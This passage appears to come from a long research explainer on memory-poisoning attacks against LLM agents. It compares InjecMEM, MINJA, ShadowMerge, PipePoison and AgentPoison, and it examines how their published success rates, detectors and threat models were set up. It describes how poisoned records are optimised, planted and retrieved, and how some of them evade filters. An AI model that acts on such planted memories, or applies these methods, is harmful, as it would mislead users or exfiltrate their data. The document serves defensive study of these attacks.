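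The second part is a short string that makes the model produce a chosen output once the record is in the prompt. The attacker can't predict what else will be in that prompt or where the string will appear, so they prepare several practice prompts and try the string at different positions in each. They look for the string c with the lowest average loss:

loss(c) = average of −log P(y | practice prompt i with c at position p)

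Here y is the chosen output, and a low loss means the model is likely to write it. The attacker can use the weights to calculate which changes to the string should reduce the loss. Without the weights, they would have to try changes one at a time and infer each effect from the model's answers.

The attacker also has to prepare before sending the single message. The practice prompts follow the layout in which MemoryOS presents memories to the model. The researchers recovered this layout by asking an agent to repeat its own prompt. An attacker who did this on the target system would need at least one more interaction. They could avoid it by running the same memory software themselves, if they knew which software it was and could get a copy.

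### What InjecMEM's 35.4% and 76.6% measure

The researchers filled MemoryOS with synthetic conversations on 19 topics, sent the malicious message, and then added conversations about other topics. They asked about 50 questions for each target topic and repeated the process ten times. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. The chosen output was an insult and a refusal to answer, so success was easy to recognise.

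The table compares the retrieval success rate with that of an attack whose first part was an ordinary paragraph about the topic.

| Questions on the topic after the attack | Ordinary paragraph | InjecMEM |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| First 10 | 25.2% | 42.6% |
| First 50 | 8.8% | 35.4% |

Broad coverage made little difference to the first question but quadrupled retrieval over 50.

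The paper's summary reports "up to 35.4%" retrieval success and 76.6% attack success. Both figures are averages across topics for the same attack, memory system and model, but they cover different sets of questions. The 35.4% covers the first 50 questions on each topic. Despite the "up to", the rate for agriculture was higher, at 47.2% over 50 questions and 75.4% on the first question. The 76.6% counts only cases where the agent retrieved the malicious record.

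*InjecMEM* pairs the 76.6% with a retrieval rate of 46.5%, giving an end-to-end rate of 35.6%. That retrieval rate appears to be the average of the three figures in the table:

(61.4 + 42.6 + 35.4) / 3 ≈ 46.5

This gives extra weight to the earliest questions, where retrieval was most likely. If the conditional rate stayed the same, the end-to-end rate over all 50 questions would be about 0.354 × 0.766 = 27%.

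When the memory instead held real conversations from the public dataset WildChat, the attack succeeded end to end on the first question in 46.0% of health tests and 40.7% of finance tests. On MemGPT, another memory system, its average end-to-end success rate was 18.1%. For that test, the researchers reused the string they had optimised for MemoryOS, which lays out its prompts differently.

Knowing the weights was essential to these results. A plain instruction to produce the chosen output, which anyone could write, never worked, even when the agent retrieved it. A string optimised for just one practice prompt also failed every time. An attacker without the weights may still succeed if the chosen output fits the user's question, which an insult doesn't. ShadowMerge planted plausible false facts without knowing the weights, and the agents it attacked usually repeated them.

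The optimised string looks like gibberish, which makes it easier to detect. A filter for statistically unusual text removed every malicious record, but at a setting that also blocked 71.8% of harmless ones. Three other detectors blocked almost no harmless records but only cut the attack's end-to-end success rate from 35.6% to between 26.7% and 29.8%. Rewriting text before storing it might be more effective, because the attack is designed for systems that store the original. The paper leaves systems that rewrite text for future work.

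### Transfer between models

An attacker who lacks the exact model might prepare the string on a similar one. *InjecMEM* tests this within the Qwen2.5 family and across three families. The table gives conditional success rates, with a dash where the paper reports no result.

| Model answering the victim | String from Qwen 7B | String from Qwen 1.5B and 7B | String from Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B | Three strings joined together |
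|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.4% | 73.6% | 70.5% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned | 75.6% | 68.8% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0% | 36.8% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0% | 64.2% | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | – | – | 43.2% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 0% | 75.4% |

A string optimised on one model kept working after that model was lightly fine-tuned, so an operator who slightly customises a public model may still be vulnerable. The string failed completely on larger and smaller models in the same family. A string optimised on two sizes at once worked on both of the other sizes tested, including one twice as large as either of the two used for optimisation.

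The string prepared on Qwen and Mistral never worked on Llama, so it did not transfer to an unseen model family. Joining three separate strings worked on all three models, but each string had been optimised for a different one. An attacker can use this method to cover several guesses about which model the agent uses, but its success is not evidence of transfer.

An attacker who used model identification to narrow the agent's model down to three candidates could include a string for each. They would need the weights of all three, and the extra questions would break *InjecMEM*'s limit of one interaction. The researchers tested no closed models, so these results don't show that the attack would work on an agent that runs on GPT or Claude.

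### How precisely the attacker has to predict the question

The attacker in MINJA must predict a term in the victim's question, but not the question itself. This is a modest assumption once the attacker has the identifier, because attackers usually choose their victim.

In ShadowMerge, by Luo and colleagues, the attacker picks a target question, the answer they want and an entity in the question. The attacker may know the question from public task templates, a shared workspace or ordinary knowledge of the field. They also know that the platform uses shared graph memory, but not what the graph contains or which model extracts relations. To choose an entity, they collect public questions and estimate how many would lead a substitute retriever to each entity or its neighbours.

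The prediction doesn't have to be exact, because Luo and colleagues tested five related questions for each entity. But those questions came from public benchmarks, which suit an attacker who relies on public examples. The attacker also needs to know the correct answer to contradict it, and in the experiments this could come from the task itself. Anyone could look up a medical fact, but an attacker would probably have to work at a company to know its rule about file sharing.

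InjecMEM requires the attacker to know only the topic of the question. The less precisely an attacker has to predict the question, the more people they can affect, but the harder it is to get their record retrieved. ShadowMerge's retrieval rate was about twice InjecMEM's, although the two attacks ran on different memory systems.

An attacker can also learn likely questions through the account itself. In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues sent 300 requests that led agents to reveal earlier users' questions, and based their malicious messages on the most representative of those questions. In a test on one patient, the attack succeeded for 73.8% of victim queries. It still succeeded for 58.3% when they used neither the revealed questions nor their method of selecting among them.

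### Rehearsing on a private copy

Attackers who can't observe the target's memory can build a similar system and observe its memory instead. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, published in September 2026, describes an attack called PipePoison that does this. The attacker plants text in external content, such as a web page or product review, and never sends the victim's agent a query. Testing on the similar system doesn't depend on how the text is later delivered, so an account holder could prepare a message in the same way.

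The attacker fills a private memory store with 1,000 harmless records on the topic and runs the malicious text through it. They give separate scores, from 0 to 1, for whether the system stores the harmful content (w), retrieves it (r) and uses it in an answer (u). Three losses show which stage to improve:

- storage loss = 1 − w
- retrieval loss = w(1 − r)
- use loss = w × r × (1 − u)

Suppose w = 0.8, r = 1 and u = 0.4. The losses are then 0.2, 0 and 0.48. The third is the largest, so a language model revises the text to make the agent more likely to use it. Each loss is multiplied by the scores from earlier stages so that the attacker doesn't work on a later stage before the text can reach it.

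An attacker with an ordinary account can't see these separate scores. The end-to-end success rate was 73% with the full method and 43% when the researchers gave the attacker only the final outcome of each rehearsal. Someone who tests messages on the real agent and reads its replies is closer to the second situation.

The researchers tested combinations of three agent frameworks and four memory systems, including Mem0. When the private copy used the same software and models as the victim, the attack succeeded in 73.4% of cases on average. They then rehearsed on three different set-ups at once and tried the text elsewhere:

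| What differed from every set-up used in rehearsal | End-to-end success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent framework and memory system | 63–64% |
| Language model and embedding model | 73–74% |
| Both | 58–64% |

The attacker therefore doesn't need an exact copy, at least among popular open-source systems. InjecMEM, by contrast, failed on unseen model families. It searches for a string that exploits one model's weights, whereas PipePoison revises ordinary text for its meaning.

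More rehearsal can make the attack less successful against some systems. The attacker stops rehearsing when a combined score reaches a set threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 increased success from 73% to 91% on a victim system identical to the private copy. On a victim with a different combination of software and models, success fell from 69% to 46% because the text had become too specialised to the private copy.

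These rates also depend on the agent reading the malicious text. In the main tests, that text was one of three items that a tool returned. When the tool returned ten items, the success rate fell to between 47% and 52%.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), which studies personal assistants, the attacker also rehearses on a local agent before planting text in outside material. The attacker gets one attempt and doesn't know the victim's model, settings or stored memories. The paper justifies the rehearsal by arguing that many assistants share the same basic design.

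### How much knowledge to assume

Testing defences against a well-informed attacker makes sense because information leaks, employees leave, and an attacker may identify a hidden model from its replies. A defence that works only while the attacker is ignorant could fail without the operator noticing. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have similarly designed systems to stay secure when the enemy knows everything except the key.

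*Metric-Normalized Posterior Leakage (mPL)* (2026), a privacy study, gives its attacker the victim's embedding model and treats the results as conservative upper bounds for attackers who know less. Using the wrong embedding model usually weakened the attack, though it mattered less for one of the three types of attacker the study tested.

This reasoning holds for the best possible attack, since an attacker can always ignore extra information, but experiments test particular attacks. A strict filter for unusual text stopped InjecMEM completely, while a filter of the same kind barely affected MINJA, whose attacker knows far less but writes fluent sentences. An operator who tested only against the better-informed attacker could trust the filter too much.

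An estimate of the risk from any ordinary user should assume less about what the attacker knows and has. If InjecMEM's attacker guessed the right model half the time and failed otherwise, the end-to-end success rate would fall from 35.6% to about 18%. The rate would be zero for an attacker who had no model's weights and relied on the plain instruction.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* takes this more cautious approach, treating knowledge of the model as part of a stronger threat model. Its attacks still got malicious content into memory in 50.46% of tests on average, and 41.05% of those successes influenced a later answer. Multiplying the two suggests an end-to-end rate of about 21%. This attacker also works through outside material, so the figures don't measure the risk from account holders. They show, however, that poisoning memory doesn't always require inside knowledge.

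It is hard to tell how much an attacker's knowledge matters when the attacker's access also changes. In Choi and colleagues' tests of a guard's memory, the attacker who wrote records directly also knew their format, so comparing this attacker with the one who had neither advantage can't separate the effects of access and knowledge. *InjecMEM*'s transfer tests are more informative because the attacker's access stayed the same and only the model used for preparation changed.

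What counts as ordinary knowledge also depends on who has accounts. The users of a hospital's internal agent may all be staff, so it is realistic to assume that an attacker knows patient numbers and typical questions, even if few staff could optimise a string against a model's weights. A shopping assistant is open to anyone, including people with that skill, and its product names are public. An operator assessing either system would need to start from what its users are likely to know.

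## How experiments turn these assumptions into success rates

A published success rate depends on the attacker's access and knowledge and on how the researchers set up the test. They choose how many malicious records enter the memory, what else the memory holds, how the victim words the question and which failures count. *MEMSAD* (Gowda, May 2026) formalises several of these choices. It compares the attacks AgentPoison, MINJA and InjecMEM and proposes a way to detect them.

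### Access levels as sets of records

Gowda describes an attacker by the victim queries they target, the number of records they add and their access level: direct write, query or single interaction. At the lowest level, the attacker can add only one record, whose content they fix in advance. If S stands for the sets of records an attacker can add, then:

S(single interaction) ⊆ S(query) ⊆ S(direct write)

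At the middle level, the records an attacker can add depend on the system. An attacker can add a record (q, a) through queries only if the agent answers q with a and the write gate π accepts the pair, so that π(q, a) = 1. A stricter gate or a model that is harder to manipulate reduces the number of records the attacker can add, even with the same account. An attacker who can write to memory directly can add any text, regardless of the gate or model.

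Gowda's experiments don't strictly follow the definition of the lowest level, which allows one record. The main InjecMEM test used 15. In a test that varied the number of records, InjecMEM's retrieval success rate rose from 10% with three to 50% with 15. Gowda doesn't report the rate for a single record.

### Multiplying the rates for each stage

Gowda's end-to-end rate, the retrieval rate times the conditional rate, starts with the malicious records already in memory. If an attempt to store a record can fail, the chance of storage has to come first:

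P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(attacker's answer | retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose researchers run 200 trials on a hospital agent. In each trial, an attacker tries to plant one record and a clinician later asks one question. The agent stores the record in 160 trials (80%), retrieves it in 120 of those (75%) and gives the attacker's answer in 60 of those (50%). The end-to-end rate is:

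0.80 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.30, or 60 of the 200 trials

The researchers could also report a headline rate of 37.5% from the same experiment by counting only trials in which the agent stored the record, or 50% by counting only those in which it retrieved the record.

Even if the stages aren't independent, this multiplication is exact when all the rates come from the same trials, each rate is measured only on the trials that passed the previous stage, and the attacker's answer never appears without the malicious record. If the rates come from separate experiments, the product is only an estimate.

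The product does not include the storage rate when the retrieval rate is already calculated over all victim queries, as it usually is in tests where the attacker plants many records.

### Why AgentPoison's retrieval rate rose from 25% to 100%

AgentPoison's retrieval rate rose from 25% to 100% when Gowda added the trigger phrase to victim queries, because this raised the typical cosine similarity between the query and the malicious record from about 0.45 to 0.78. Earlier reproductions had left the trigger out of the queries, contrary to Chen and colleagues' method.

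The higher figure is the right one for judging AgentPoison as its designers intended it, but it assumes that the attacker has direct write access and can also put the trigger into the victim's query. An ordinary account doesn't provide a way to insert the trigger. Gowda suggests that an attacker could do so by controlling the agent's front end or using a prompt injection.

MINJA and InjecMEM had to work with plain queries. In a store of 1,000 synthetic records, their retrieval rates were 14% and 7%, respectively. Comparing these rates with AgentPoison's 100% therefore means comparing attackers with different powers as well as different methods.

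Retrieval rates also depended on what the store contained. When Gowda replaced some of the synthetic records with factual passages from Wikipedia, MINJA's retrieval rate rose to 58% and InjecMEM's fell to zero.

### Action rates taken from other papers

The retrieval rates in *MEMSAD* are measurements, but the conditional rates behind its end-to-end figures are not. Gowda calls them "modelled" and projected them from the original papers. Gowda also measured how often GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's action when it could reply only in text:

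| Attack | Retrieval, measured | Action, modelled | Action, measured with GPT-4o-mini | End to end, using the modelled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, with trigger | 100% | 68% | 20% | 68% |
| MINJA | 14% | 76% | 0% | 11% |
| InjecMEM | 7% | 57% | 0% | 4% |

With the measured action rates, the end-to-end figures would be 20%, 0% and 0%.

Gowda may also have counted retrieval failures twice for MINJA. The modelled rate is very close to the 76.8% average that Dong and colleagues report, which is an end-to-end rate and so already reflects those failures. If Gowda took the figure from there, multiplying it by 14% counts them again.

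The zero success rates don't prove that MINJA is harmless, because Gowda's malicious records contained obvious commands, whereas the original attack stores an ordinary question with false reasoning. GPT-4o-mini might reject a command and still miss a false claim about a patient's number.

Gowda also tested an agent that could use five tools, including email, a calendar and stored credentials. AgentPoison made it take a harmful action on 24 of 50 queries (48%). This is an end-to-end rate because it covers all 50 queries, although Gowda lists it as the conditional rate. The agent retrieved a malicious record for 47 queries, so the conditional rate was 24 of 47, or 51%.

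In the MINJA and InjecMEM tests, the agent took no harmful actions, but it retrieved a malicious record for only five of the 50 queries in each test. Zero harmful actions in five cases is weak evidence that the agent resists malicious records once it retrieves them, because the 95% confidence interval for the rate of harmful actions after retrieval runs from 0% to about 52%.

*MEMSAD* also estimates how the danger grows as people keep using the agent. If r is the retrieval rate and a user asks m questions, the chance of retrieving a malicious record at least once is:

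1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

At MINJA's rate of 14% and five questions per session, the probability of retrieving the malicious record at least once reaches 95% after four sessions. Gowda calls this the probability of "compromise", but a retrieved record does no harm if the agent ignores it. The formula also treats the questions as independent, though a person who keeps asking about one subject may retrieve the record every time or never.

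### A detector and its limits

Gowda's detector relies on the fact that a malicious record has to resemble likely questions for the agent to retrieve it. Before the system saves a record, the detector compares it with recent user queries and rejects it if the similarity is well above the average for a sample of harmless records. For a simplified version of the detector, Gowda proves that gradually changing a record's embedding to escape detection also makes the record harder to retrieve.

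In the main test, the detector produced no false alarms but caught only 40% of MINJA's records and 20% of InjecMEM's. It caught all of AgentPoison's records when Gowda calibrated it on queries containing the trigger, and none when the calibration queries were plain. An operator wouldn't normally know the trigger in advance.

Gowda acknowledges several other limits. Replacing words with synonyms can get malicious records past the detector without making them harder to retrieve. The detector also needs representative queries. When it was calibrated on unrelated ones, it flagged more than 95% of harmless records. And the guarantee can fail if a user deliberately distorts the query history, which matters a great deal here because any account holder can add to that history by asking questions.

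The detector might also work less well with an agent like EHRAgent, whose genuine records are past questions and so resemble recent ones. Gowda's test store instead mixed reminders, preferences, facts and other notes.

This detector, combined with a watermark on legitimate records and a set of test queries, caught every malicious record. Gowda says the watermark can't stop MINJA, because the agent itself writes the record, and credits the detector for the perfect score. But in the same comparison, the detector caught 40% of MINJA's records and the test queries caught 7%, so together they could have caught at most 47%. The detector did better against MINJA in some other set-ups, which may explain the discrepancy, but the perfect score is not reliable evidence about attackers who use ordinary accounts.

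### Storage and use in *Hidden in Memory*

Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attacker who plants text in documents, and measured each stage of the attack on more recent models. The table shows how often the assistant stored the false memory through its own memory tool, and how often it acted on the memory once the memory was in its prompt. The later queries were closely related to the attacker's goal. "Behaviour" covers goals such as recommending a brand, and "agent action" covers goals such as sending files to a particular server.

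| Model | Stored, behaviour | Stored, agent action | Used, behaviour | Used, agent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 42% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 54% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 69% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 83% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 85% | 80% |

When a separate program chose what to store, storage rates were lower for every model. For agent actions, GPT-5.5's rate fell from 91.5% to 46.5%.

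For the last two columns, the researchers supplied the false memories themselves so that every model faced the same number of tests, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rarely stored memories meant to cause harmful actions. Its 60% therefore measures how it treats memories it would mostly have refused to save.

Pulipaka and colleagues also followed attacks through all the stages and included failed writes in the end-to-end rate. In 100 agent-action tests with closely related queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored three false memories, then retrieved and acted on all three. Its conditional rate was 100%, but its end-to-end rate was 3%. GPT-5.4 had a lower conditional rate, 86.3%, but a higher end-to-end rate, 63%.

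Their results also include a case where multiplication probably gives the wrong answer. For later queries that had little to do with the attacker's goal, they estimated an end-to-end rate of 27.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro with an embedding-based retriever:

0.66 stored × 1.00 retrieved × 0.417 used ≈ 0.275

The 41.7% came from a different retrieval method, in which a language model chose which memories to show the assistant. It selected only 12 of the 66 stored memories, probably those that seemed most relevant, and the assistant acted on five. When the researchers put every memory in the prompt, Gemini acted on seven of the 66, giving an end-to-end rate of 7%. An embedding-based retriever that returned all 66 would probably give a similar end-to-end rate, far below 27.5%.

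The choice of test cases can affect the success rate even more. Pulipaka and colleagues took some of their attacks that had already succeeded, tried them on the public website for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and got the model to store the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the attack can work on a real product, but it doesn't show how often a new attempt would succeed.

### What MemSecBench and MemForm leave out

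*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model. On average, the malicious content remained in memory in 84.2% of cases, and 50.3% ended with the harmful result.

Their counts show the stages multiplying exactly. With the agent OpenClaw, its own memory files and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the malicious content was in memory after 298 of 310 attempts. The attack went on to succeed in 183 of those 298 cases:

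298/310 × 183/298 = 183/310 ≈ 59.0%

These rates apply only after the attacker's text has reached the agent. Chen, Xie and colleagues say they do not model how an attacker gains access to an account or session, and their attacker doesn't have to be a separate user. In one case, an attacker uses an ordinary interaction to plant a rule in a smart-home assistant, which later follows the rule and shares information about the homeowner's locks and cameras. If the assistant's memory is private to the homeowner, a stranger using their own account couldn't plant that rule, and the benchmark doesn't estimate how often a stranger could get into the homeowner's session.

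The later tasks also contain cues that give the agent a natural reason to retrieve the malicious memory, which is useful for studying what happens after retrieval. The biggest loss came when the agent had to decide whether to follow the memory. Of all cases, 76.1% reached retrieval, but only 53.7% went on to influence the agent's decisions. An attacker who can't choose the victim's task might lose many more cases at retrieval.

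*MemForm* takes a different approach, changing one part of memory formation at a time. The researchers alter the stored content, the evidence behind it, the situations it covers, the selection of experiences that the agent keeps, or the order in which it processes them. They count only questions that the agent answers as intended both with no memory and with clean memory:

success rate = eligible questions that the poisoned memory changes / all eligible questions

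Suppose an experiment tests an agent on 100 questions, of which 60 are eligible. If poisoned memory produces the attacker's answer to 45 of those 60, the success rate is 75%, although the attack changed only 45 of the 100 answers. Excluding the other 40 questions helps isolate the effect of the poison, but it makes the rate a poor estimate of how often users would get bad answers. Each model also has its own set of eligible questions, so comparing the models' rates doesn't show which is safer.

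In *MemForm*'s multiple-choice tests, average success ranged from 35.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 84.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. *MemForm* does not measure what an attack costs or how often it succeeds end to end in deployed systems. It also does not establish whether an outsider could make the same changes as the researchers.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent kept its intended behaviour for 77.5% of eligible questions when it processed genuine experiences in random order, but for only 42.1% when the researchers chose a harmful order. An account holder can choose the order of their own messages, but usually can't control when other people's messages arrive or which experiences the system discards.

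### How many attempts the attacker gets

A success rate for one attempt can be much lower than the chance of succeeding eventually. Suppose a filter blocks 90% of attack messages. One message has a 10% chance of getting through, but with 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The chance is lower if the messages share the same wording, but a test with no limit on attempts is still weak evidence of a filter's value in a system that limits each account's attempts. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, August 2026) caps the number of attack queries for each pair of victim and target terms.

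When Pulipaka and colleagues counted a write as successful if any of several versions of the attack worked, Gemini 3.1 Pro's end-to-end success rate for agent actions rose from 60% to 70%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 3% to 8%. They treat this as a separate threat model because the attacker gets several attempts instead of having to choose a single version in advance.

The papers measure the limit in different units. A MINJA "attack query" contains five or six messages, while Gowda counts stored records, so a limit of 15 could mean 90 messages in MINJA but 15 records in Gowda. An operator also needs to know whether the limit applies to each account or to all of the attacker's accounts together.

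### A checklist for stating the threat model

A paper about attacks from ordinary accounts should answer nine questions:

- Interface: what can the attacker send, and can they upload files or give feedback?
- Sharing: whose queries can retrieve the attacker's records?
- Write gate: what decides whether the system stores an interaction, and can the attacker influence it?
- Visible output: does the attacker see only answers, or also reasoning, actions or token probabilities?
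- Outside knowledge: what do they know about the model, the memory system and the victim?
- Query budget: how many messages, attempts and accounts do they have?
- Initial records: how many genuine records does the store hold, and do any concern the victim's question?
- Victim queries: who writes them, and how closely do they match what the attacker expected?
- Defences: which ones are active, and does the attacker know about them?

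The table lists the answers to these questions for Dong and colleagues' MINJA, Luo and colleagues' ShadowMerge, *InjecMEM* and MEXTRA, based on their main tests. The last row shows what each headline rate measures.

| | MINJA | ShadowMerge | InjecMEM | MEXTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | Queries, plus feedback if the agent asks for it | One ordinary message | One message, sent directly or through a compromised tool | Queries |
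| Sharing | Shared store, or a hijacked account | Shared graph memory | Shared store needed if the victim has a different account | Shared store |
| Write gate | Two agents store everything; RAP filters by success, which the attacker can vouch for | A model extracts relations and the system merges them | MemoryOS saves every interaction | Not relevant; the researchers fixed the store |
| Visible output | Answers; visible reasoning would help | The attack doesn't depend on replies | Not needed for the attack message, but a reply revealed the prompt's layout beforehand | Answers from EHRAgent; actions from RAP |
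| Outside knowledge | A victim term and a target term | A likely question, its correct answer and an entity in it | The model's weights, the prompt's layout and a topic | The agent's purpose; in one variant, also how it compares queries |
| Query budget | 10 or 15 attack queries per pair, or about 60–90 messages | One message per entity | One message per topic | 30 requests per agent |
| Initial records | Four for EHRAgent, none for the others | 20 unrelated interactions and one true statement | Synthetic conversations on 19 topics | 200 |
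| Victim queries | 10 or 30 new questions per pair, all containing the victim term | Five related questions per entity, from public benchmarks | About 50 per topic | None; the attacker asks all the questions |
| Defences | None; screening tested separately | None; paraphrasing tested separately | None; detectors tested separately | None |
| Headline rate | 76.8% of all victim queries | 93.8% of all victim queries | 76.6% of victim queries that retrieved the record | 25% of stored questions from EHRAgent, 13% from RAP |

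The headline rates for MINJA and InjecMEM are almost identical, but only MINJA's includes victim queries that retrieved no malicious record. InjecMEM's end-to-end rate, which also counts those queries, is 35.6%, less than half of MINJA's. This comparison still isn't fair, because MINJA's attacker could send dozens of messages, while InjecMEM's could send only one but had the model's weights.
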